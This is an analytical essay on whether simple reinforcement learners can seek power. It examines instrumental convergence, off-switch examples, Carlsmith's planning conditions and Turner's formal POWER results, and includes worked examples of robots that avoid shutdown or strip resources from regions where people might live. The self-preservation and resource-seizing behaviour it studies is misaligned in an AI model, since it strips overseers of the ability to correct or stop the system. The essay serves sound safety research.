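# Does Power-Seeking Require Foresight and Memory of Past Threats? The Case of Simple Reinforcement Learners

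## Instrumental goals, power and reinforcement learning

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, and so tend to pursue them. The usual example is staying in operation. Researchers who worry about the risks of AI rely on the thesis because it lets them predict, without knowing a machine's goals, that it will probably resist being shut down.

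The standard illustration is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone switches it off. In slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He concluded that a robot with a given objective has an incentive to disable its own off-switch.

The robot in Russell's line seems to reason that someone may press its off switch, that it then couldn't fetch the coffee, and that it should therefore disable the switch. Many machines don't reason like this and just repeat what earned reward before. Suppose the coffee robot is one of these and is rewarded only when it delivers a cup. Must it foresee being switched off, or have been switched off before, before it acts to prevent this? Or could it come to avoid the switch without any notion of what a switch does?

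### Goals, power and threats

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps the agent reach another goal. For the robot, coffee is the final goal and a charged battery is an instrumental one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the convergence thesis its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some instrumental goals would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

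He argues that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future has a reason to survive, because if it is still around later, it can often do something then to advance the goal. This is true even if the agent only wants to fetch coffee and places no value on its own survival.

The thesis claims both that certain means are useful and that agents will pursue them, but a means can be useful to an agent that never pursues it. The claim that these means are useful is also disputed. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper that applies decision theory to agents with randomly selected desires, finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more options later. It finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list.

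In this literature, power is the ability to reach a wide range of outcomes. Its usual forms are resources, open options and continued operation. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, report a formal version by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a state as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. This is roughly how well an agent starting from that state could do, on average, across many possible tasks. A running robot with a full battery is in a more powerful state than one that is switched off, because it could still turn to any of the tasks and the other could turn to none.

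A threat is anything that may end the agent's operation or take away its means of reaching its goal, such as a person ready to switch it off, a flat battery or a flight of stairs. Something can be a threat even if nobody intends harm and the agent does not recognise the danger.

"Power-seeking" has two senses, and arguments about simple machines go wrong when they switch between them. An agent seeks power in the behavioural sense if it regularly acts in ways that gain or keep power, whatever the cause. It seeks power in the motivational sense if it acts this way because it represents power as a means to its goal. Suppose two coffee robots both take a longer route that avoids the corridor with the off-switch. The first does so because it has worked out that someone in the corridor may stop it, while the second follows a table of numbers in which the longer route happens to score higher. They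 behave identically, so both seek power in the behavioural sense, but only the first does so in the motivational sense.

Both senses appear in earlier work. Steve Omohundro, who wrote two early papers on the subject, used "basic drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them, which is close to the behavioural sense. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He pointed out that people in modern societies have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Ngo and colleagues are nearer to the motivational sense when they describe a system as planning towards internally-represented goals, meaning that it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours.

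It is harder to say exactly where the motivational sense begins. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) use the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of acting with an intention, in which the agent wants an outcome, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The robot with the table seems to lack the belief. Ashton and Franklin nevertheless argue that such machines can have intent, partly because philosophers already count habitual human actions as intentional even when nobody deliberates over them. They may be right about intent, but power-seeking in the motivational sense also requires representing power as a means, which a habit need not involve.

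### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step the robot is in some state, which here is just its battery charge, high or low. It takes an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back to the charger. It then receives a reward, which is a single number: 1 for each can, 0 for recharging, and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. Nobody tells the robot which action is right, so it has to find out by trying them.

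The policy is the rule, fixed or learned, that gives an action for each situation. It may be a lookup table or involve a long computation. A sensible policy for the can robot is to search when its charge is high and recharge when it is low.

Recharging earns nothing, so the case for it rests entirely on what comes afterwards. To take account of that, the learner aims at the discounted return, the sum of all later rewards with a smaller weight on the more distant ones:

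G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ the reward on the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and the robot collects one can, spends a step recharging, and then collects two cans, its return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. If it instead skips the charger, finds a second can on the next step, and then runs out of battery, its return is 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (−3) = −0.53. If γ is 0, only the first term is left and both runs have a return of 1.

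Sutton and Barto call an agent with a discount factor γ of 0 "myopic", and say that it becomes more farsighted as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 per step for ever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Writers on AI safety use "myopic agent" a little more broadly, for any agent trained to maximise only immediate reward or reward within a short fixed period.

Many tasks come in episodes, such as games of chess or trips through a maze. An episode finishes in a terminal state, after which no more reward arrives, and a reset then puts the learner back at a starting position. The next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. In training, a switch-off can be one way for an episode to end. The coffee robot gets no −3 for it. It only misses the reward for the coffee it would have delivered, and then it starts again with everything it has learned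 intact. This can happen ten thousand times in a simulator, though a robot in an actual office may not get a second try.

A learner often carries a value function from one episode to the next. This function estimates the discounted reward that will follow from a state or an action. The charger gives no reward itself but has a high value because cans follow. Sutton and Barto show how a program can learn such estimates by playing noughts and crosses. The program keeps a table with one number for each position, estimating the chance of winning from there. Won positions have the number 1, lost or drawn positions have 0, and undecided positions start at 0.5. After each ordinary move, the program shifts the earlier position's number a small fraction of the way towards the later position's number. If the fraction is 0.1 and the later position is a win, the earlier number rises from 0.5 to 0.55.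 Over many games, these changes spread back from the end of the game to the opening moves.

The program usually takes the move with the highest number, but sometimes it picks another at random, because otherwise it might never reach positions that would have turned out better. This is called exploration, and every trial-and-error learner needs some. If the coffee robot always takes the corridor with the switch, it never gets evidence that the other corridor is safer.

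### Two ways of choosing an action

A model-free learner improves by trial and error, without being given or explicitly learning a model of the world to plan with. A planner has such a model and uses it to predict the results of each possible action before acting.

Two people drive to work over the same bridge every morning. One has a map of the town in her head and picks the quickest route. The other turns left at the roundabout because turning left there has worked for years. On an ordinary day nobody could tell them apart. When the radio reports that the bridge is closed, the first driver takes the tunnel. The second, if he acts only from habit, can't use the news because he has no map on which to mark the closure. He turns left, meets the barrier, and may need several such mornings before he starts turning right.

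Sutton and Barto give an exact version with a rat in a maze. The rat makes two turns to reach one of four boxes. Left then left gives a reward of 0, left then right gives 4, right then left gives 2, and right then right gives 3. Both kinds of learner end up going left, then right, for the 4. If the rat is then placed directly in that box and finds that the reward has dropped to 1, a planner can switch at once to two right turns, for a reward of 3. A model-free rat has to run the maze again, possibly many times, before its stored values fall.

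Psychologists have used the same idea to test real rats. In a 1981 experiment that Sutton and Barto describe, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They took the lever away, let the rats eat pellets freely, and gave some of them injections that made them sick. When the lever came back, these rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although pressing had never led to sickness. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. The sickness sharply reduced pressing in the less trained group but hardly affected the other. The usual explanation, which not every psychologist accepts, is that the rats planned their presses at first and long practice turned pressing into a habit.

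The same test would work on a coffee robot. An experimenter would move the off-switch to the other corridor and tell the robot about the change without letting it run the new route. A robot that plans would change course, but a model-free robot would keep avoiding the old corridor even though the switch is no longer there.

### Foresight and farsightedness

Foresight is using a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions before acting. Farsightedness is giving weight to later reward, however the agent computes its choices. Although the two words are nearly synonyms in everyday English, the difference is important for simple learners, because an agent can give weight to later reward without having a model of the world.

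The can-collecting robot can be farsighted without predicting events. With a table of learned values and a γ of 0.99, it heads for the charger when its charge is low because recharging has a higher value than searching. Sutton and Barto describe values as predictions of reward, but a value predicts only an amount, not the events that produce it. A low value alone wouldn't show whether the problem was a flat battery or a shortage of cans.

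An agent can also foresee a danger without acting to avoid it. If we replace the robot's table with a perfect simulator of the office and its own battery, and set γ to 0, the robot can predict that two more searches will leave it stranded in a corridor. It still searches, because rewards after the next step have no weight in its choice.

Bostrom's paper uses both ideas. His argument for self-preservation starts from a goal that extends into the future, which is farsightedness. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is foresight.

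### What "simple" means

Here, a simple learner has no explicit model of the world, does not deliberate when it acts, and has no concept of itself. Ashton and Franklin note that the policy stays fixed once training is over, and the learner chooses an action by looking it up. The can robot has no concept of itself even though it responds to its own battery. In Sutton and Barto's framework, a robot's motors and sensors usually belong to the environment, not the agent. To the learner, the charge level is therefore a fact about the world, like the position of a door, with nothing to mark it as the robot's own, and being off is a state after which no reward comes.

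Simple learners can still be very capable. The noughts-and-crosses program learns to set traps several moves deep for a shortsighted opponent, without modelling that opponent or searching through future moves. In the 1990s Gerry Tesauro combined the same method with a neural network to play backgammon, a game with about 10²⁰ positions, and according to Sutton and Barto his program eventually outplayed the best human players. Neither program entirely lacks foresight, since both compare the positions that their own next moves would produce, and later versions of Tesauro's also searched a little further ahead.

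A harder problem is that a machine trained by a "model-free" method may still learn to plan, because the term describes only how the machine learns. Ngo and colleagues point out that a single neural network could come to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its internal connections without a built-in planner. How far existing networks do this is an open question, but the paper cites some evidence that it can happen, including a network in a simple car-racing game that learned to predict the results of its actions as a by-product of model-free training. A table with one number for each state and action has no room for a planner, so if a table comes to avoid the off-switch, foresight cannot be the explanation. Anyone who wants to exclude foresight in a large network first has to rule out that the network learned to plan.

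## The argument that only a planner seeks power

Staying on would help a coffee robot deliver coffee, but that doesn't mean the robot will act to stay on. A thermostat could keep a house warm for longer if it stopped the owner from unplugging it, but thermostats don't do that.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes two claims. Goal Realization says that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit says that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom's version of the convergence thesis asserts Goal Realization and takes Goal Pursuit to follow from it. Thorstad thinks Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one. He writes that money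 would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

A thermostat has no moral restraints, yet it does nothing to keep itself plugged in, because nothing inside it connects the plug with the temperature of the house. Thorstad mentions a related difficulty but doesn't pursue it: arguments for Goal Pursuit often assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise for them, which may not be true.

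The usefulness of staying on can change a machine's behaviour only if it affects the process that picks the machine's actions. Foresight is one way this can happen. An agent with a model of the world can work out that it needs electricity, predict what would cut it off, and act to prevent that. Thorstad doesn't discuss foresight in these terms, but several of the writers he cites rely on it to argue from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit.

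### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) relies on foresight in *The basic AI drives*, although he claimed that his arguments apply to neural networks, genetic algorithms, theorem provers and several other architectures, if they are powerful enough. His definition of an artificial intelligence requires only that it have goals and try to accomplish them by acting in the world. But he then assumed that any AI that is at all sophisticated will have some ability to "look ahead and envision the consequences of its actions", and will choose the actions it believes are most likely to meet its goals. A machine that does this is a planner, whatever its architecture.

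From this starting point he derived several drives, including to improve oneself, protect one's goals from alteration, avoid harm and acquire resources. His example is a chess-playing robot. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he pointed out that the robot plays no more games once someone turns it off or destroys it. Any action that lets this happen therefore has very low utility (a score for how desirable an outcome is) for the robot. He concluded that the robot will act strongly to prevent it.

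Letting a technician walk over to the plug does the robot no immediate harm. It gets a low score because the technician then pulls the plug, and the robot stops and can't play any more chess. A planner can use its model to predict this sequence before the technician moves. A robot without a model can't do that, so if it has a low score for letting the technician pass, it must have learned that score another way, such as by trial and error.

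Omohundro later condensed the argument in a blog post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): a system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stop people from turning it off, because it plays no chess when it is off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands this and explains it to his friends.

The sentence is good advice for anything whose goal is to play chess, but this is only Goal Realization. The nephew gets from there to a prediction about the robot by imagining himself in its place, working out what to do. A lookup table can't work anything out, so even sound advice has no effect on it.

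It is also unclear how much foresight a sophisticated machine needs. Tesauro's backgammon program eventually outplayed the best human players while looking only a little way ahead, so great skill at a task is weak evidence that a machine can look far ahead.

### Carlsmith's conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes planning one of the conditions a system must meet before his argument applies to it. He doesn't assume that capable machines plan, and he warns that people have often been wrong when they argued that an AI would need some ability for a task because humans use that ability.

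He calls this condition agentic planning. A system meets it if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. His main examples are human ones, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. In each case, a person uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes to pick actions whose outcomes score well by some set of criteria.

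He adds a condition that he calls strategic awareness. The planner has to make its plans using a model that is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power. Roughly, it should be able to predict how events would unfold if it resisted an attempt to switch it off, about as accurately as a person could.

Foresight helps a machine avoid only the dangers its model includes. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat some of the world's best Go players, meets only the planning condition. Carlsmith counts it as a planner, but its model covers only the Go board. It can foresee losing a group of stones but has no way to represent being unplugged.

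Carlsmith chose these conditions to identify the kind of thinking a system needs before arguments about the usefulness of power apply to its behaviour. A machine that doesn't plan might still hoard resources or evade shutdown for some other reason, but predicting this would take a different argument. In a footnote, he suggests that it might be possible to restate the case for concern in terms of how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. He thinks the case is strongest when it rests on planning.

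He counts a system as a planner if its workings are close enough to planning to justify the same predictions, and he doesn't require any particular mechanism. A coffee robot with a table of learned values can pass this test until someone moves the off-switch and tells the robot.

Carlsmith gives a longer list of conditions in a later essay, part of a series on building very capable AI without losing control of it. He describes an AI as going rogue when it seeks or keeps power in problematic ways that nobody intended. In the typical case, he argues, the AI must be able to search over plans, choose one and execute it, and this planning must drive the behaviour. A language model asked for a business plan may write a decent one without choosing its words for their predicted effects. People also do many things without planning them, although they are able to plan.

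The AI also needs what Carlsmith calls execution coherence, which means its later behaviour is consistent enough to carry out the plan it chose. People often lack this consistency, for instance when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't.

Finally, the AI's search has to include a rogue option. An employee may never have thought of embezzling from her company, and might reject the idea at once if she did. Carlsmith contrasts her with a person who has no conscience and would happily rob an elderly neighbour, but never thinks of it. He is more worried about relying on an AI to miss an option it would take, because people would then be safe only as long as the AI kept making a mistake by its own standards.

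The same conditions apply to a coffee robot that avoids the off-switch by planning. It has to choose its route by planning, even if it also has habits it could follow, and it has to keep to the long corridor after choosing it. Its search also has to include the long corridor, which a route-finder that considers only the shortest path would never find.

Even a good planner may have no reason to seek power. Carlsmith requires that the AI care at least a little about outcomes in the world, and that it be farsighted enough to care about them over the time it takes to gain power and then use it. If the AI has ten minutes to finish a coding task, breaking into other computers for extra processing power may take too long to be worthwhile.

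Going rogue must also be the best option overall. Carlsmith imagines an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company and thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to abandon her normal life and live abroad under another name. She may also dislike lying and stealing, fear the police, and be fairly happy in her job. Whether she tries to take the money therefore depends on more than how useful it would be to her.

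Carlsmith also describes a route to power-seeking that doesn't fit this pattern. Power might at first be useful to an AI for something else, and reinforcement might then lead the AI to value power for its own sake. He considers this a real possibility but sets it aside because it depends on how particular systems learn. The usual argument for convergence depends only on what would help with a wide range of goals.

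### The trip to the airport

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, tie power-seeking to planning more closely than Carlsmith does and call it "fundamentally a feature of planning". They mean a particular kind of power, because they think the word covers several different things.

One kind of power is control over resources that matter to people, such as the US president's control over money and other people's work. Another is being in a position to achieve many different goals, which is close to Turner and colleagues' definition of power. Levinstein and Rushing argue that an AI with goals will seek what they call goal-robust power, which is being well placed to achieve one particular goal in many different circumstances. A chess player who takes control of the centre early doesn't yet know how she will win, but she has improved her chances against most of her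 opponent's possible moves. Someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home has little need for this kind of power.

They don't think an AI seeking goal-robust power would necessarily try to control resources. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems needs to stay alive and have somewhere to live, but she might decide that getting very rich would take too much time away from mathematics.

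Levinstein and Rushing's main illustration involves two people travelling to an airport. One has money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down, and the other doesn't. The money gives the first traveller more power because it lets her change her plan when something unexpected happens. They argue that seeking this kind of power requires at least four capacities, which they explain using the trip.

The traveller needs goals, in the sense that she can distinguish how the world is from how she wants it to be. She wants to be at the airport but has neither a taxi nor a train ticket, so she can see that she won't get there unless something changes. If she confused what she wanted with what was true, she couldn't tell a good plan from a bad one.

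She also needs to assess difficulty, which means judging the strengths and weaknesses of her plans. In the example, if she tries the train first, she can still switch to a taxi, but once she gets into a taxi or onto a bus, she can no longer take the train. Trying the train first therefore leaves her with more ways to reach the airport, even if a taxi would be just as quick.

Backward tracking means starting from the goal and asking what must be true to reach it. The traveller needs transport that will get her to the airport on time. She can also ask what would help if something went wrong, which might lead her to think of carrying money for a taxi.

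Decomposition means asking the same question again about each answer. The bus and the taxi both depend on the traffic, which depends on roadworks and the time of day. The train may depend on track maintenance instead. The traveller can then see that a taxi is a good backup if the bus breaks down but a poor one if the road is jammed.

Levinstein and Rushing argue for each capacity by asking what an agent needs in order to look for a robust plan, and their answers are plausible. But people can be well prepared without having looked for one. Suppose a man keeps a banknote in his phone case because his mother put one there when he was at school, and he has replaced it out of habit ever since. When his bus breaks down, he has money for a taxi, like the traveller who thought ahead. Spending the note usefully may take thought, but he didn't need any of the four capacities to carry it.

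Seeking power in the motivational sense therefore requires these capacities, but in the behavioural sense the man seeks power if he regularly carries the money, whatever the reason.

### The argument in full

Someone who thinks that simple learners don't seek power could build on these works as follows:

1. Power is worth gathering because of future threats.
2. An agent responds to future threats only if it anticipates them.
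3. An agent anticipates future threats only if it remembers earlier ones.
4. Simple learners neither anticipate future threats nor remember earlier ones.
5. Therefore, simple learners do not seek power.

None of the writers above puts forward this whole argument. Levinstein and Rushing come close to premise 1 when they say power is valuable because it is useful against future challenges. They and Carlsmith also defend a form of premise 2, and Omohundro assumes one when he makes looking ahead part of his account. Carlsmith comes nearest to the conclusion. He thinks people can probably get a lot of useful work out of AI systems that aren't dangerous in the way he describes, for example because planning doesn't drive their behaviour.

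None of them defends premise 3. It is a reconstruction of the natural thought that a machine which learns from experience could not expect a danger it has never met.

The conclusion follows only if Premise 1 means that threats are the sole reason to gather power, which is a stronger claim than it appears to make. If there are other reasons, a learner that ignores threats could still gather power. It is hard to believe that there are none. Omohundro argues that more space, time, energy and matter would help with almost any goal, and that a better algorithm would improve a machine's performance from then on. Neither point involves a threat. Even in an office with no off-switch and no stairs, a coffee robot whose battery never ran down could deliver more coffee if it had a tray that held four cups. Turner and colleagues' theorems about power also concern how many options an agent has, whether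 or not anything threatens it.

Premise 2 has a different problem, because "responds" and "anticipates" are both ambiguous. The traveller with taxi money didn't need to predict that this bus would break down on this road. Levinstein and Rushing stress that the money helps her with events she did not foresee. For premise 2 to be true even of planners, it can require only that an agent anticipate that something may go wrong.

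The word "responds" is more problematic. Carlsmith mentions squirrels burying nuts for the winter as a case where arguments about the need for planning might lead to wrong predictions. A squirrel born in the spring has never seen a winter, and it may bury nuts without knowing that one is coming. If so, natural selection explains the behaviour without foresight, because the squirrel's ancestors buried nuts and survived, and the squirrel inherited the behaviour from them.

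If responding to a threat means acting because one represents the danger, the squirrel doesn't respond to the winter. Premise 2 is then true almost by definition, but it supports only the conclusion that simple learners don't seek power in the motivational sense. If responding means regularly acting in ways that protect against the danger, the squirrel does respond, and premise 2 is false unless squirrels plan. Someone who reads the premise in the motivational sense and the conclusion in the behavioural sense will think the argument proves more than it does.

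A defender of the argument could reply that the squirrel inherited its behavior from ancestors that survived the winter, while the coffee robot has no such ancestors. The reply is fair, because the squirrel example shows only that something can take the place of foresight. Whether a robot's own trial and error can do so depends on what it learns from the rewards it receives.

### A danger that a planner has never met

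A simple case is enough to test premise 3, the claim that anticipation requires memory of earlier threats. Suppose an engineer unpacks a new coffee robot that plans. Nobody has ever switched it off, and it has no records of what happened to other robots. Its model contains a floor plan and a few facts about its machinery, including that its wheels need power to turn and that a red switch cuts the power. Staff are asked, in a wall notice the robot can read, to switch off any robot they see in the short corridor. The engineer then orders a coffee.

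The robot works backwards from its goal, as the traveller did. The coffee can reach the desk only if the wheels turn, which requires the power to stay on, so the robot needs nobody to press the switch. Given the notice, there is a real chance that someone in the short corridor will press it. Suppose the robot puts that chance at one in five.

The short corridor would get the cup to the desk on the tenth step, and the long corridor would get it there on the twelfth. If the reward for delivering the cup is 1 and γ is 0.99, the two routes have these values:

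Short corridor: 0.8 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.73

Long corridor: 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.90

The robot therefore takes the long corridor on its first trip. It has anticipated a threat without remembering one, so premise 3 is false.

People also prepare for events they have never experienced, as when they write wills or install smoke alarms in houses that have never caught fire. If premise 3 were true, no agent could anticipate a danger that it can meet only once, such as permanent shutdown.

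Omohundro's argument for self-protection doesn't depend on memory either. His chess robot needs to know that it can't play chess while it is off, but nobody needs to have turned it off before. In his 2008 talk he makes a more general point about weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. His example is a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They could keep travelling in a circle, spending time and energy without ending up better off, and others could take advantage of this.

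Omohundro argues that evolution and economic competition put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. An AI that examines its own structure could look for every possible weakness and fix it before anyone exploited it. He is writing about irrational preferences, but the same reasoning applies to an off-switch. Before anyone presses the switch, a planner can inspect its own design and learn that the switch would stop it.

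A defender of premise 3 could reply that the new robot's information must still come from past experience. The engineers who built its model knew what the switch does because they or others had pressed switches before. Perhaps anticipation requires only that the agent have some information from the past, not that it remember a threat itself. This weaker claim is probably true of any planner whose model is accurate for reasons other than luck.

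The weaker claim doesn't help the argument, because it no longer distinguishes planners from simple learners. A table of learned values also stores information from the past, whether or not it counts as a memory of a threat.

The defender could instead drop premise 3. If simple learners can't anticipate threats, premise 2 already implies that they don't respond to them, whatever they remember. The argument would then depend entirely on anticipation, and the defender would still have to explain why a robot that predicts nothing, but has learned to take the long corridor every time, isn't seeking power.

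## What the power-seeking theorems assume about threats and the future

The argument works only if premise 1 means that threats are the only reason to gather power. The coffee robot's four-cup tray already counts against that, because it gives the robot more means. An agent may also want protection, as when the robot carries a spare battery in case the charger fails. Or it may do better with more options. For example, a junction that leads to three kitchens is more likely to give the robot access to the best kitchen in the building than a junction that leads to only one.

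The reasons can overlap, since a spare battery also lets the robot travel further. But more options, like more means, can be useful even if nothing ever goes wrong. Several researchers have stated the convergence thesis mathematically, so we can check which of these reasons their results depend on and what kind of concern for the future those results require.

### Taking resources without an enemy

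Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe a universe made up of separate regions. At each step the agent acts in every region. Some actions require resources, some use them up, and some produce more. The agent gives each region's final state a utility, adds these up, and follows the complete strategy with the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of the region has the same utility. Its only reason to act there is to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action in a region a "cheap lunch" if it yields new resources without any permanent loss of resources. Their example is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first but returns it later.

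They prove that if a cheap lunch needs only resources that an optimal strategy leaves spare, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region, though others may not. If the extra resources allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every optimal strategy takes something from the region. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could ever lose from changes to the region.

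Their toy example of this is the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

Suppose two regions have three bits each. The first has a weight of 1 and starts as 000. The second has a weight of 0 and starts as 101. If the agent leaves the second region alone, it has to burn one of the zeros in the first region to get the energy to change another, and it scores 1. If it burns all three bits in the second region, it can turn the first into 111 and score 3.

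Nothing in the Bit Universe can attack the agent, take its energy or switch it off, so the agent has no threats to anticipate or remember. It still strips the second region because energy is useful, which makes the Bit Universe a counterexample to premise 1.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask the reader to imagine that people live in one of the regions. The agent can harm them without regarding them as rivals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that, even with more energy available elsewhere, a powerful machine would leave Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, and sunlight alone brings each square metre of land about 10⁷ joules a day. They are replying to writers who have argued that resources are so abundant that such machines would leave humanity alone.

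The agent in the model has to care about the future. Burning a bit never raises the score by itself, so an agent that counted only the next step would have no reason to do it. The model's agent cares only about the final state, however long it takes to get there, which makes it as farsighted as an agent can be.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has two limits that matter for simple learners. First, it assumes that the agent always follows the best strategy, which they admit amounts to assuming that the agent is more or less omniscient. The model doesn't show whether a practical algorithm would find that strategy. Second, it treats survival crudely. One could add a state after which the agent's actions have no effect, but they consider this ad hoc because the agent isn't really part of its environment. The model is therefore much better evidence about gathering resources than about avoiding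 shutdown.

### A definition of power

Shutdown is central to Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*. Turner and four colleagues published the final version in 2021 as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. They write their measure of power in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

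POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state whose power we want to know, and γ is the discount factor. R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward it gives to state s. V\*(s, γ) is the discounted return of an agent that starts in s and acts optimally for R. E is the average over reward functions drawn at random from some distribution.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. A reward of 1 on every later step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The fraction at the front turns this sum back into 1, which keeps POWER on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

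Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that has been permanently shut down stays in one state whatever its goal, so the POWER of that state is the average reward, 1/2, which is the lowest any state can have. If an agent can instead move to any of three permanent states, it will pick the one with the highest reward. The highest of three such rewards is 3/4 on average, so that is the POWER of the agent's current state.

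Nothing in the formula refers to danger, foresight or memory. A threat can appear only in the map of the environment, for example as a corridor that leads only to the off state.

### How many goals favour staying on?

In a simple example, an agent must choose between a shutdown state, which it can never leave, and a hub. From the hub, it can move to any of three other states, where it must then stay forever. The rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties practically never happen.

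If γ is near 1, the single step in the hub hardly affects the agent's total discounted reward, so the optimal policy leads to whichever of the four permanent states has the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be that state, so shutdown is optimal for 1/4 of reward draws and avoiding it for the other 3/4.

If γ is near 0, only the next reward matters. The agent compares the shutdown state with the hub, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for only half of reward draws.

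For values of γ in between, the answer depends on the distribution. It is simple if each reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. On the scale of a single step, shutdown is worth its own reward, and the hub is worth (1 − γ) times its own reward plus γ times the highest of the three rewards beyond it. The chance that the shutdown reward falls below any given number between 0 and 1 is that number, so the share of reward draws that favour the hub is the hub's average worth:

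(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

This gives 62.5% when γ is 0.5 and 72.5% when γ is 0.9.

The hub has a POWER of 3/4 and the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, whatever γ is. But when γ is near 0, an agent that cares only about the next reward chooses the hub no more often than chance would predict. In this example, the tendency to avoid shutdown comes from giving weight to later rewards. Turner uses "farsighted" in this sense in his early title, so the title doesn't imply foresight.

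The 2019 paper similarly compares waiting one step for a choice of three permanent states with having a choice of two straight away. With the same uniform rewards, waiting gives more POWER only if γ is above 2/3. Turner also proves more generally that optimal policies favour some paths over others in this way only if a path's chance of being optimal changes with γ.

Because of symmetry, the result for γ near 1 doesn't depend on the exact distribution. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four permanent states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and another state gets it in the other 18. For every reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown reward with each of the others in turn gives three counterparts that favour staying on.

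The final version applies this idea to whole sets of possible futures. If the set of futures one choice leads to contains a relabelled copy of the set the other leads to, then under certain conditions at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. Shutdown usually offers a single future, in which the agent stays off, so fewer rearrangements tend to favour it. For shutdown, Turner and his colleagues consider agents that maximise their long-run average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1. The same kind of counting shows that most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man and, more surprisingly, keeping a game of noughts and crosses going as long as possible.

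In the example above, the agent has fixed rewards and goes to its one favourite permanent state. It enters the hub for three of the four possible favourites because those three lie beyond it. When it enters, it is heading for one of those states and has no use for the other two, so it isn't trying to keep its options open. The number of options mainly helps an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal predict which way it will go.

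An optimal agent may even choose a state with less POWER. Turner and his colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second move is optimal for two thirds of the reward functions, because it can be a more direct way to reach a particular goal. The theorems are about power-seeking only in the behavioural sense, and only as a tendency across many goals.

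### Problems with counting

The figure of 3/4 depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose the robot has a status light that stays lit after shutdown, and the robot can choose one of five colours for it before shutting down. If each colour counts as a separate permanent state with its own independent reward, there are eight permanent states, and the robot stays on in only three of them. With γ near 1, avoiding shutdown is then optimal for 3/8 of reward draws.

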